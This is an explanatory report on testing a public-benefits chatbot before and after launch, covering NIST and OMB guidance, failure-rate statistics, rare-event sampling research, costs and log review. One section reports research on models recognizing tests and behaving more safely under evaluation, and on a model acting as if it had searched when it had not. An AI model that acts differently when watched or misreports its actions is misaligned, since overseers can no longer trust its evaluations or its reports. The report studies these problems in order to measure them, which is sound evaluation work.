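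The Generative AI Profile of July 2024 is closer to what a chatbot's owner needs. Autio, Schwartz and colleagues wrote it, under the title *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, as a companion to the framework. President Trump revoked the Biden executive order behind it in January 2025, but NIST still lists the profile among its current publications. Pre-deployment testing is one of the profile's four main subjects. The profile advises organizations not to generalize from narrow or anecdotal tests, and to check the sources that a system cites. Its actions are suggestions, and each organization picks those that suit its own goals, so it sets no minimum number of questions either.

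The newer guidance deals more with measurement. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft, AI 800-2, in January 2026, with comments due by March 31. The draft, which is still not final, covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analyzing and reporting the results. It is meant for technical staff, including those at organizations that deploy AI. ExecutiveGov reported that it recommends stating the uncertainty in results and not generalizing too far from a benchmark. In August, NIST (2026) released another draft, AI 200-2, and sought comments from people who evaluate AI and people who use their reports.

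NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) followed on November 24, with comments open until February 22. ("SI" is NIST's new abbreviation, apparently for super intelligence.) Uplift normally means how much better people perform a task with an AI system than without it. Measuring it is useful for a tool that caseworkers use, but less so for a chatbot that claimants use alone.

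In July, NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, published practices for automated evaluations. The practices do not cover red-teaming, interpreting results or how evaluators should build their own evaluations, so a benefits office will need other sources for most of its guidance.

The testing clause in M-25-21 does not require federal agencies to follow the framework, the profile or any of the drafts. An agency can make them binding on its own staff through internal policy, or on a vendor through a contract. The policy or contract should name the particular practices required, because a general promise to "align with NIST" is very easy to meet.

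### Testing services for federal agencies

Federal agencies can do some of this work on USAi, a shared platform that GSA launched in August 2025. According to GSA's *AI in action* (2025), agencies can compare models from different vendors without exposing sensitive data and use dashboards to track performance. Bordoloi (2026) reported in June that more than 25 agencies were using the platform and that GSA planned to add 16 more by the end of the year. USAi was free at first, but GovWin IQ's *The Latest Federal AI Developments Impacting Contractors* reported that GSA was going to charge for it.

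GSA is working with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to make the USAi platform more useful for testing. In March 2026 GSA announced that the center would help it select and interpret benchmarks and carry out hands-on testing in real federal workflows. According to NIST, the center will also help GSA and its partner agencies develop methods for evaluating performance, security and functionality on the platform.

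A benefits office could use USAi to choose a model by putting the same 100 questions to several, but it would still have to test the finished assistant separately. Kelley (2026) reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that NIST's AI Technology Evaluation service also grades models rather than finished chatbots, in selected areas and on data that developers have not seen.

### A one-page plan for the benefits assistant

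This plan is for the version that tells people whether they seem eligible. The numbers are an estimate of what a medium-sized office could manage. A test of this size would usually miss an error that occurs once in 10,000 answers.

| Step | What the team does | Questions | Runs each | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Harms | Appeals, call center and privacy staff, with two former claimants, list and rank up to ten harms | – | – | – |
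| 2. Answer keys | Caseworkers define acceptable, incomplete and harmful answers; a second person checks every hard case | – | – | – |
| 3. Everyday test | Random enquiries from last year, in whatever language people used | 500 | 3 | 1,500 |
| 4. Hard cases | 40 situations, each in plain English, English with typing mistakes, Spanish, and a long personal story | 160 | 5 | 800 |
| 5. Red-teaming | Four caseworkers or legal aid lawyers and eight former claimants spend three hours each; a program then varies what they found | Open | 1 | About 2,000 |
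| 6. Repair | Developers fix the faulty part, and testers rerun each failed question | As needed | 10 | As needed |
| 7. Retest | 200 sealed everyday questions | 200 | 3 | 600 |
| | 10 new hard situations in the same four wordings | 40 | 5 | 200 |

Of the 40 hard situations, ten involve outdated rules, ten involve misleading premises, eight involve people in crisis, eight involve complicated households, and four involve hostile instructions in an uploaded document. Because every situation appears in both English and Spanish, the team can compare failure rates between the two languages. A question fails if any of its runs produces a harmful answer.

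Three caseworkers grade the 3,100 answers from steps 3, 4 and 7. Two of them independently grade one answer in five, and the third settles disagreements. At three minutes per grading, this takes 186 hours, or 62 hours each. A model from a different developer grades the same answers, along with 100 planted errors, and a caseworker rechecks any answer that the model failed but a person passed. For the 2,000 automated red-teaming attempts, the model reads the answers first, and staff then read everything it flags plus 100 of the answers it passed.

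## How many tests it takes to find a rare harmful output

The plan for the benefits assistant includes testing it on 500 everyday questions. An assistant that will mislead 100 people next year would probably give no harmful answers to those questions, and most officials would then feel ready to launch it.

### The chance of seeing a failure

Let p be the failure rate for one kind of harmful answer. Suppose that testers draw their questions at random from those claimants really ask, run each one once and never misjudge an answer. Each test then has a chance p of showing a failure and a chance 1 − p of coming out clean. If the tests are independent, meaning that one result has no bearing on the next, the chance that all n come out clean is (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore:

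1 − (1 − p)^n

For an error in 1 of 10,000 answers, 500 tests give 1 − 0.9999^500, or about 5%.

| Failure rate | Harmful answers per million | Chance that 500 tests show at least one | Tests needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 99% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 39% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 5% | 29,956 |

The last column comes from setting the formula equal to 0.95 and solving for n, which gives n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), where ln is the natural logarithm. Since ln(0.05) is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, n is about 3/p. The agency needs about 30,000 tests to have a 95% chance of catching the error about appeals at least once.

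*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) applies the same reasoning to rare inputs that trigger unsafe behavior. For a trigger that comes up once in 1,000 inputs, it gives 2,996 tests for a 95% chance of encountering the trigger at least once, and 4,606 for a 99% chance. The trigger first appears after 1,000 tests on average, but an agency that runs only 1,000 tests has just a 63% chance of encountering it.

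These figures are for a single kind of harm, and the plan lists up to ten. If each of the ten occurred once in 10,000 answers, 30,000 tests would have only a 60% chance of producing all of them at least once. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 53,000 tests.

Measuring how often a problem occurs takes more tests than detecting that it exists. Suppose 30,000 tests produce three failures, the number expected at a rate of 1 in 10,000. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate then runs from about 20 to 290 harmful answers a year. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) suggests on the order of a million samples to reliably estimate the rate of an event that occurs once in 100,000, which would produce about ten failures.

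### What a clean test rules out

An agency that has seen no failures in n tests still needs to know how high the failure rate, p, could be. The usual upper limit is the rate at which n tests would produce no failures only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for small p gives p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

After 500 clean tests, the limit is 3/500, or 0.6%. For the benefits assistant, that allows up to about 6,000 harmful answers a year. The true number may be zero, and the result doesn't mean that 6,000 is likely. But the test cannot distinguish well between zero and several thousand, so an official who signs for the remaining risk should see the larger number. An honest entry in an impact assessment would be "No harmful answers in 500 tests, which is compatible with up to 6,000 a year."

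In the specimen assessment, the first test produced 4 wrong refusals in 300 answers, and a test of 300 new questions after the repair produced none. That is good evidence that the repair helped, because at the old rate there would have been less than a 2% chance of seeing no wrong refusals. But by the rule of three, the rate could still be as high as 1%, or 2,500 wrong refusals a year among the expected 250,000 questions.

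### Graders that miss failures

These figures assume that the grader catches every failure. If it misses a fifth of them, the chance that a test produces a recorded failure falls from p to 0.8p. The agency then needs 30,000 / 0.8, or 37,500 tests, and 500 tests with no recorded failures are consistent with as many as 7,500 harmful answers a year instead of 6,000.

It is realistic to assume that an automated grader misses a fifth of failures. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, compared an automated grader's scores with one author's for 200 answers to risky requests. The grader caught 76% of the failures, and at that rate the agency would need about 39,500 tests.

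False alarms are the bigger problem. The published figures imply that the same grader flagged about 16% of the acceptable answers. At that rate, 30,000 tests of the benefits assistant would produce about 4,900 false alarms and perhaps two or three real failures. A grader that answers narrow questions about benefit rules should do much better, but even a 1% false alarm rate would leave 300 answers for a caseworker to read.

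More tests can make up for a grader that misses failures at random, but not for one that always accepts the same mistake, such as leaving out the 10-day limit for keeping payments during an appeal.

### Repeated and similar questions

The plan runs each of its 500 everyday questions three times, for 1,500 answers. If every answer had an independent 1 in 10,000 risk of failure, the chance of seeing a failure would be 14%. If instead the assistant always fails on one question in 10,000 and never on the others, repeating the questions leaves the chance at 5%. Kelly and colleagues found both consistent and intermittent errors, so real assistants are somewhere in between.

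The same problem affects a program that turns 300 questions into 30,000 by rewording them. If the wording makes no difference to the assistant, the agency has in effect run only 300 tests. The 800 answers in the plan's hard cases likewise cover only 40 situations, so the true sample size for finding a situation nobody has thought of is closer to 40.

Wording often makes a difference, though. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had a model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests. For one request, about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 was about 1 in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst of its 25 paraphrases. Models are trained to refuse such requests, so wording may matter less for questions about appeal deadlines.

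Unless the tests are independent, *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* can show only that m tests have at most an m × p chance of hitting the trigger. This limits the agency's chance of success but doesn't guarantee a minimum.

### Failures in one group or language

Suppose that a tenth of claimants write in Spanish and that all the harmful answers are in Spanish. An overall rate of 1 in 10,000 is then 1 in 1,000 among Spanish answers. A random sample of 30,000 questions still has a 95% chance of producing at least one harmful answer, because about 3,000 of the questions will be in Spanish, but a sample of 30,000 English questions would produce none.

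An agency that suspects Spanish is the weak point can test 3,000 Spanish questions and have the same 95% chance of finding a harmful output with a tenth as many questions as random sampling would need. This is the best argument for testing groups separately. The agency also needs enough questions from each group to draw conclusions about it. Among 500 random questions, about 50 would be in Spanish, and even if none of those 50 produced a harmful output, the failure rate in Spanish could still be about 6%.

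A small group, such as widowed claimants asking about a late spouse's overpayment, might send one in 2,000 of the enquiries an agency receives. The agency would need 6,000 random questions for a 95% chance of including even one from this group.

### Tests that differ from real use

The formula gives the chance of finding failures among the questions and conditions that the testers sampled. If those differ from real use, a larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the failure rate under test conditions, which may not match the rate in real use.

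In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether past conversations could be used to forecast how often a new model would misbehave after release. They took past ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details and the model's last reply, and had the new model write that reply instead. An automated grader then counted how often 20 kinds of misbehavior appeared. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the rate observed after release. Forecasts from older conversations, taken from the public WildChat collection of 2023 and 2024, were less accurate but still useful, with an average error of a factor of 2.44 compared with 1.75 for recent ones.

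Differences in the technical setup caused larger errors. The researchers predicted that GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator, while acting as if it had searched, in 1.7 of 100,000 replies. The actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. They traced most of their largest errors to differences between the test environment and the live product, and estimated that with a perfect copy, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. A benefits office that tests a slightly different copy of its chatbot could make an error of similar size without knowing it.

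### Models that recognize a test

A model may also behave differently in tests because it can distinguish them from real use. Williams and colleagues gave complete records of GPT-5.2's work to a separate copy of the model and asked it to classify each as a test or real use. The copy labeled as tests 98.9% to 100% of the records from each group of traditional tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. The tests were identifiable mostly by their format, such as exam-style questions.

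A model can recognize a test without changing its behavior. In two groups of tests for misaligned behavior, GPT-5.2 reasoned explicitly about being evaluated in 1.2% and 26.8% of samples, compared with 0.018% in production. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) reports that models refuse more often when they show signs of recognizing a test, so a test could make them look safer than they are. This is a correlation, and an alarming request might cause both the recognition and the refusal. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, found that "evaluation awareness" covers at least three weakly related traits. Only 1 of 15 correlations between measures was statistically significant. An agency can therefore learn little about how a chatbot will behave from a vendor's single score for evaluation awareness.

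For a benefits office, the danger that a model will behave better in tests than in real use is probably moderate. A model that misreads the manual will most likely misread it during a test too. The risk is greater for behavior the model can adjust, such as going along with a claimant's false belief. If the assistant made such a mistake once in 10,000 real answers but only one-fifth as often in tests, 30,000 tests would have a 45% chance of exposing it instead of 95%.

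The best precaution is to use real inquiries, unedited. When Williams and colleagues replayed real conversations, all three of their measures of test recognition came within a factor of 2.6 of the production rate. An agency can check its own questions by mixing them with real ones and asking another model to pick out the tests.

### Sampling where failures are likely

Random sampling is wasteful because nearly every test of a good system finds no harmful output. Suppose the assistant gives a harmful answer to one in five questions about a deceased spouse's overpayment, and one inquiry in 2,000 is on that subject. The overall failure rate from this cause is 1/5 × 1/2,000, or 1 in 10,000. If the agency asks 500 questions on that subject, about 100 will get harmful answers, and the agency can divide that 20% failure rate by 2,000 to get the overall rate.

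In importance sampling, the tester samples heavily where failures are likely, then weights each failure by the question's probability in real use divided by its probability in the test. The weights correct for the deliberate bias but not for dangerous subjects the tester never samples, so the method depends on how well the tester identifies those subjects.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) automated that search for very small models. They fed the models random strings of text fragments from eight sources, such as Python code and Spanish words, and estimated how often a model would rank a particular fragment as the most likely to come next. They ran about 4.3 billion random inputs per source to find the true probabilities, which lay between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, then limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs.

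Two of the methods, both forms of importance sampling, searched for inputs that made the target output more likely. They were guided by the model's internal gradients, which show how changing an input would change the output. Another method recorded the model's internal activity, split each record into two parts and recombined the parts as if they were independent. That turned 65,536 records into about 4.3 billion artificial ones without any search for a bad input. Importance sampling gave the best estimates, recombination came next, and both beat random sampling. But the models had at most four layers, the inputs were mostly gibberish, and the target was a single word or part of a word, whereas identifying a wrong explanation of an appeal requires evaluating whole sentences.

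*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) revisited this setting because the importance sampling methods often found no triggering input for the rarest targets and estimated the probability as zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted such estimates using the true probabilities, which a real tester would not have. The new method moves toward the rare output in stages, within the model's internal activity. It mostly beat the best earlier method when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates counted much more, the older recombination method could do better because it tends to overestimate. A benefits agency would usually prefer that bias, since an underestimate costs claimants money and an overestimate mainly leads to extra checking.

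### Methods that need the model's internals

Several methods from 2026 work on complete answers from larger models. In one, Angell and colleagues add a signal to a model's internal activity that makes the model less safe, collect answers from this altered version, and weight each answer by how likely the original model was to write it. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, so 500 were enough to estimate probabilities around 1 in 10,000. They also found that Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when asked each one once at its most predictable setting, but gave a harmful answer to 74% of them at least once when each was tried 10,000 times.

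*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that instead alters the model's weights and needs no examples of the failure to start. For one family of events rarer than 1 in 10 million, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as random sampling, counting the computation used for training. The researchers tested only events whose true probability they could establish, such as the presence of certain text fragments, and the larger of their two models had only about 2.6 billion parameters. The same study found that the physics-based sampling in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) produced no instances of events rarer than about 1 in 100,000.

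Liu and colleagues leave the model unchanged. Their software pauses a batch of half-written answers and uses the model's internal activity to predict which ones are likely to become harmful. It copies those, drops some of the others, and adjusts each remaining answer's weight so that the total probability stays the same. The estimate is correct on average even if the predictions are poor, though poor predictions make it less precise.

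*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) examines whether extra training has made a failure rarer, which many buyers want to know. Two thousand runs per model typically showed no failures before or after the training, but seeing no failures does not establish the failure rate. The paper's method requires both versions of the model to provide the probability of every possible next token (a word or part of a word).

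An agency that rents a model can't run any of these methods as published, though the model's developer could. The methods also estimate only how often a model fails on one fixed prompt, while the agency needs to know how often it fails across the million different prompts that claimants send.

### Methods that need only questions and answers

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives each prompt its own failure probability and forecasts how high the worst prompt's probability will be once many more people use the system. The forecast relies on a pattern among the prompts most likely to fail. If Q(n) is the failure probability that only one prompt in n exceeds, then −ln Q(n) tends to shrink by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold.

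Suppose that the worst question in 100 fails once in 1,000 tries, and the worst question in 1,000 fails once in 100 tries. If Q is the probability of failure, the values of −ln Q are 6.9 and 4.6, a ratio of two thirds. Continuing the pattern gives 3.1 for the worst question in 10,000, 2.0 for 100,000 and 1.4 for a million. The last value corresponds to a failure probability of about 26%, so the agency would expect some claimant to ask a question that the assistant gets wrong about one time in four, although no test question failed nearly that often.

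The researchers fit this line to the ten worst prompts in a test set. Their forecasts of the probability of specific harmful outputs were within a factor of ten of the true worst case 72% of the time and underestimated it 34% of the time. A simpler method that fit all the prompts underestimated it 72% of the time. Most of these experiments used probabilities read directly from the model. A smaller one used only repeated answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, 100 to 500 per prompt, and its forecasts remained accurate.

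An agency could run that version through an ordinary connection to its chatbot, but it would need many tests. Collecting 100 answers to each of 500 questions already takes 50,000. The method also needs about ten questions that produce a harmful answer at least some of the time. If none do, the agency has no trend to extrapolate. The forecasts assume that future questions resemble the test questions, and the researchers checked them only up to deployments about a thousand times the size of the test.

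Broadwater and Broadwater offer a more efficient way to choose which prompts to test again. They ran 5,694 risky prompts five times each on two small open models, then 150 times each. For Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, the share of unsafe answers hardly changed, from 7.50% to 7.54%, but the number of prompts with at least one failure roughly doubled, from 771 to 1,554. A program trained on the first round ranked the prompts that had produced no unsafe answers by their predicted risk of failure. The top tenth contained 25% of the failures that the first round had missed for Qwen and 19% for Google's Gemma 3n, compared with the 10% expected from random choice.

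Much of the gain came from simply ranking the clean prompts by their similarity to prompts that had already failed, which worked almost as well for Qwen. A benefits office can do this in an afternoon. For example, if a question about a late husband's overpayment fails once, the team can rerun every clean question about deaths and overpayments 50 times. However, the study's failures were far more common than 1 in 10,000, and the ranking works only after some prompts have failed.

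In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) use the cross-entropy method to focus testing on inputs that are likely to fail. In general terms, the tester runs a batch, includes more of the kinds of question that failed in the next batch, and weights the results at the end to estimate the true failure rate. They found that models with indistinguishable benchmark scores can have substantially different failure rates. The basic procedure should work without access to the model's internals, if the agency can describe its questions by features such as topic, language and length and knows how common each combination is.

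*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of commercial models that used only prompts and responses. The researchers' program starts with 1,000 random prompts, keeps the 100 that produce the most extreme responses, and creates variations of those prompts that produce responses at least as extreme. Each round reaches responses about ten times rarer than the last. Using 3,700 prompts, the researchers estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.6 would write more than 20,000 tokens in response to about 1 in 3,000 of their random prompts. Random testing would have needed about 9,000 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such response.

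The result is weak evidence about real use, as the researchers acknowledge. Their prompts were random strings of text fragments, and generating them with a different small model changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100. The method also needs a scale on which responses get gradually worse. Response length provides one, but an answer that gives 30 days instead of 60 is simply wrong, so the program would have no intermediate responses to build on.

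For most agencies, replaying real enquiries, as Williams and colleagues did, is the best place to begin, because the results apply directly to the people the chatbot will serve. It needs only past questions and access to the finished product. But it is still random sampling, and the researchers warn that a failure occurring once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. An agency could sensibly replay several thousand enquiries, add extra questions on subjects where caseworkers distrust the chatbot's answers, and spend the remaining budget on questions similar to those that failed.

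### What 30,000 graded tests cost

The computing is cheap. Suppose each test sends the model 4,000 tokens of instructions, manual passages and question, and the model writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning and answer. A plausible commercial rate for a capable model in late 2026 is $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written. At that rate, each answer costs 4.5 cents and 30,000 answers cost $1,350. Using a second model to grade the answers, reading 1,500 tokens and writing 300 for each, adds $450 in total.

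Human grading costs far more. Grading 30,000 answers at three minutes each takes 1,500 hours, or about nine months of one employee's time. If an hour costs the agency $50, the grading costs $75,000, most of the $90,000 testing budget in the specimen assessment.

| | Human graders | Model grader, with human checks |
|---|---|---|
| Answers tested | 30,000 | 37,500, because the model misses a fifth of failures |
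| Cost of answers | $1,350 | About $1,700 |
| Cost of model grading | – | About $550 |
| Answers that people read | 30,000 | 375 false alarms and 1,000 answers that the model passed |
| Cost of people's time | $75,000 | About $3,400 |
| Total | About $76,000 | About $5,700 |

Even if the model cost five times as much, the second approach would cost less than $15,000. But this calculation leaves out answer keys. Writing a key for each of 30,000 different questions, at ten minutes each, would take 5,000 hours and cost $250,000.

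An agency can avoid most of that by writing one check for each harm on its list and applying it to every answer. For example, the grader could compare any statement about appeal deadlines with the rules. This works well for deadlines, income limits and other people's personal details. It works less well for eligibility, where the correct answer depends on the claimant's circumstances, so the agency might keep individual answer keys for a few thousand of those questions.

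A small city that receives 10,000 questions a year would need three years of records to collect 30,000 real ones, and some of the rules would have changed in that time.

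## Approving the launch and watching the system afterwards

Most agencies will launch after far fewer than 30,000 graded tests, so someone has to approve an assistant that may still make undiscovered errors. Staff then have to look for those errors while the assistant is in use. Of the seven minimum practices in M-25-21, testing and the impact assessment come before launch, and the other five continue for as long as the agency uses the system.

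### Who accepts the risk

Vought tells agencies to let trained, accountable officials at the "lowest appropriate level" accept the risk of an AI use, and encourages them to choose someone who is responsible for the program's results. In the specimen assessment, this is the director of benefits operations, who knows how a wrong answer can harm a claimant. But the director's budget would benefit from the expected saving of $600,000 a year in call center time. A more senior official would have less to gain from the launch, but would probably know less about benefits and spend less time reviewing the file. An agency could let the director accept the risk when the test results meet a limit set beforehand, and refer the decision to a more senior official when they don't.

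The director's signature is separate from the system's security approval, the Authorization to Operate, so an outsider should ask for both documents.

The director must receive the independent reviewer's comments before signing the impact assessment, but does not have to look at the test results or any of the system's answers. Reading the 20 worst answers would take about an hour and give the director a much better idea of the risk than the percentages alone.

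### A limit set before the test

Suppose that before anyone tests the eligibility version, the director writes down that it may wrongly turn away at most 250 eligible people a year, or 1 in 1,000 given 250,000 eligibility questions a year. In the specimen assessment, the repaired assistant answered 300 new questions without a wrong refusal. That result is clearly insufficient under the limit, because it is compatible with up to 2,500 wrong refusals a year. The agency would need about 3,000 tests without a wrong refusal. A director with no written limit would see that the team had fixed a problem, and would probably sign the approval after the first 300.

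The director could pay for 2,700 more tests, which would take 135 hours to grade. The developers could instead change the assistant so that it never tells people they seem ineligible and passes those cases to the call center. That might be the better product, but nobody would have had a reason to consider it without a written limit.

A strict limit will sometimes block a good system. An assistant that wrongly refused only 1 person in 10,000 would still fail at least one of 3,000 tests about a quarter of the time, and the team would then want to test again. If the team runs 1,750 more tests after a single failure and approves the assistant if they all pass, the chance of approving an assistant whose true failure rate is exactly at the limit rises from 5% to nearly 8%. This may be acceptable, but the team should set the rule for a second round before starting the first.

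### When use must stop

An agency must safely discontinue a high-impact AI function that does not comply with the minimum practices. Vought also requires a plan for suspending high-impact AI that "is not performing at an appropriate level". He doesn't define that level, so the agency should use its launch limit and add a rule that staff can apply day to day. It might, for example, switch off answers about appeals as soon as staff confirm two harmful ones in a month. It doesn't have to shut down the whole assistant, because the order to discontinue applies to the AI function that doesn't comply.

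The agency also needs staff who can take over the questions if it switches the assistant off. If it has cut call center staff to save money, switching off the eligibility version would send about 4,800 questions a week back to a smaller team, and managers would be tempted to leave a faulty assistant running. Keeping the old staffing level for the first year would be prudent, although it would delay most of the expected saving.

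### Pilots and limited releases

M-25-21 exempts a pilot from all the minimum practices, including testing, on four conditions:

1. The pilot has a limited scale and duration.
2. The Chief AI Officer has certified that it may go ahead, and the agency tracks the certification centrally.
3. When possible, people who may interact with the AI can opt in and out, with enough notice to make an informed choice.
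4. The agency applies the minimum practices where practicable.

The memo does not limit how many users a pilot can have or how long it can last. Its requirements for notice and a way to opt out cover pilot participants but not people who use the system after the full launch.

Young saw pilots as the final stage of testing and exempted AI from the minimum practices while an agency tested it in controlled conditions, but generally not when the agency used it in real conditions. Under the 2025 memo, a pilot can be the first stage of testing.

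An early pilot is useful because claimants ask questions no tester would think of. If 5% of them use the assistant for three months, they will ask about 12,500 questions, 25 times as many as the plan's everyday test includes. An error that occurs once in 10,000 answers would have a 71% chance of appearing at least once. The pilot also uses the live product, so its results don't depend on how closely a test copy matches the real one.

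One objection to a pilot is that it gives wrong answers to people with real claims. If an undiscovered error affects 1% of the assistant's answers, about 125 of the pilot's 12,500 answers will be wrong. Testing 300 questions beforehand would have had a 95% chance of exposing that error and taken 15 hours to grade. Staff also have to read the pilot's answers to find errors. Reading all of them would take 625 hours, and if staff read only a tenth, the chance of seeing an error that affects one answer in 10,000 falls from 71% to 12%. Volunteers may also differ from other claimants, since people who are in crisis or read little English are probably less likely to opt in.

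An agency should therefore run the cheap tests first and use the pilot to look for problems those tests missed. The fourth condition supports this order, because a 300-question test is practicable for almost any agency that can afford a chatbot. An outsider who hears that a system is exempt because it is a pilot should still ask for the test results.

An agency can also test the assistant on real questions without giving anyone unchecked answers. For a few months, the assistant could draft replies for call center staff, who would work out their own answers before reading the drafts and record any disagreements. This would slow the calls, and callers phrase things differently from people who type, but it would reveal many errors before the public saw them.

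After the pilot, the agency can open the assistant to a quarter of claimants and then to everyone. Young told agencies to scale up new or updated features gradually where possible, to leave time for monitoring. M-25-21 omits this instruction but does not prevent agencies from following it.

### Yearly and periodic review

The duties after launch are looser in the 2025 memo, as the table shows. The 2024 requirements on notice, opting out and appeals applied only to rights-impacting AI.

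| | 2024 memo (Young) | 2025 memo (Vought) |
|---|---|---|
| Human review | At least once a year and after significant modifications | "Periodic", where feasible |
| Testing after launch | Renewed real-world testing in every review | Testing where feasible, and reassessment on a schedule the agency sets |
| Who takes part | An internal authority that neither developed nor operates the system | Not specified |
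| Notice of an adverse decision | Required | Not mentioned |
| Opting out for a human alternative | Where practicable | Only in pilots, when possible |
| Appeals | Human consideration and possible remedy, where practicable | Timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate |

A fixed yearly review is a crude schedule for a chatbot whose vendor may replace the model more often. A requirement for "periodic" review lets an agency review its assistant every month or every three years. With the yearly minimum, though, outsiders could easily tell when an agency had missed a review.

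Rerunning a 600-question test each year would give the agency only about a 6% chance per run of seeing an error that occurs once in 10,000 answers. To find such a rare error in a reasonable time, staff have to read what the assistant tells real claimants.

### Reading the logs

A log is the stored record of each question and answer. The benefits assistant produces a million logs a year, and reading 1% of them at three minutes each takes 500 hours, about a quarter of one employee's time. Reviewers would find the harmful answer about appeals only once a year on average, and by then the assistant would have misled about 100 people. The agency would need three years of this review to have a 95% chance of finding the answer at least once.

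The same 500 hours can achieve much more, as the table below shows. The figures are based on the assumptions that questions about appeals make up 5% of the total and produce all the harmful answers, that people recognize every harmful answer they read, and that a grading model misses a fifth of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones.

| What staff read | Hours a year | Harmful answers found a year | Average wait for the first | People misled by then |
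|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random 1% of all answers | 500 | 1 | 1 year | 100 |
| A random 10% of all answers | 5,000 | 10 | 5 weeks | 10 |
| A random 20% of answers about appeals | 500 | 20 | Under 3 weeks | 5 |
| Everything a model flags after reading all answers | About 500 | 80 | 5 days | 1 |

At the prices used earlier, having a model check every answer would cost about $15,000 a year. Agency staff should still read a random sample, because the model may miss the same mistake every time. If they read only answers about appeals, they would miss harmful answers on other subjects.

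Some officials doubt that agencies have the resources for human review. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) quotes Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the Department of Agriculture, who told a conference in October that "we just don't have the resources anymore". He would give AI tools minimal privileges, let them do the work and report back, and continuously monitor the networks they run on. This may be a sensible way to contain a tool that acts on computer systems, but network monitoring wouldn't catch a chatbot that misstates a deadline. The agency would still need a person or another model to read the chatbot's answers.

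M-25-21 also requires a fail-safe to minimize the risk of significant harm, when practicable and consistent with the agency's existing practices. The simplest fail-safe for the assistant is to hand the conversation to an employee when the search step finds no relevant passage, or when the question concerns a deadline the claimant may already have missed.

### Feedback, complaints and appeals

Agencies must offer users and the public a way to submit feedback, where appropriate, and use it in decisions about the AI. A button for rating answers is easy to add and will catch rude, slow or useless replies, but it is much worse at catching false ones. For example, a claimant who is wrongly told that she doesn't need to appeal may well give the answer a high rating.

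A person misled by the chatbot will probably discover the error months later, when she contacts the agency about a decision she can no longer challenge. The agency can find these cases by having appeals staff ask everyone who files late what they relied on. If 100 people are misled each year and half of them eventually file late, this question could identify up to 50 of them, compared with one from reading 1% of the logs. Appeals staff have to pass the answers to the team that runs the chatbot, which in a large agency may work in another building under another director.

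Investigating a single complaint can reveal the full extent of a problem. Suppose a widow complains about the advice she got on her late husband's overpayment. If the earlier figures for that subject hold, staff who search a year of logs will find about 500 conversations about it. Reading them will take 25 hours and reveal about 100 harmful answers. The agency can then fix the fault and, if it knows who asked, write to the people affected.

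M-25-21 requires agencies to offer an appeals process to people affected by "AI-enabled decisions", and an agency may extend an existing process to do this. This works for the version of the assistant that marks applications for a caseworker. It may not help someone whom the plain version misled, because the agency made no decision with AI that she could appeal. The most useful remedy would be for the agency to accept her late appeal when the log confirms that the assistant gave her the wrong deadline. This would also give claimants a reason to report such errors, which would help the agency find them.

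### When the system changes

Vought includes changes in "the conditions or context in which it is used" among the significant modifications that call for reassessing a system, so reassessment may be needed even if the software hasn't changed. For example, if the agency puts a link to the assistant on its page for bereaved families, questions about a late spouse's overpayment might rise from one in 2,000 to one in 200, which would increase harmful answers from 100 a year to 1,000.

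Changes that the vendor makes without telling anyone are harder to deal with. M-25-21 requires monitoring designed to detect changes to a system after deployment, so the agency can't wait for a notice. It can put the same 100 questions to the live assistant every night and have another model grade the answers, which would cost about $2,200 a year. If a new model gets one answer in 20 wrong, the first night's test will almost certainly reveal it. The test will seldom reveal a new error that occurs once in 10,000 answers, but a sudden change in the length of the answers, or in how often the assistant declines to answer, suggests that something has changed and that the team should rerun the full test.

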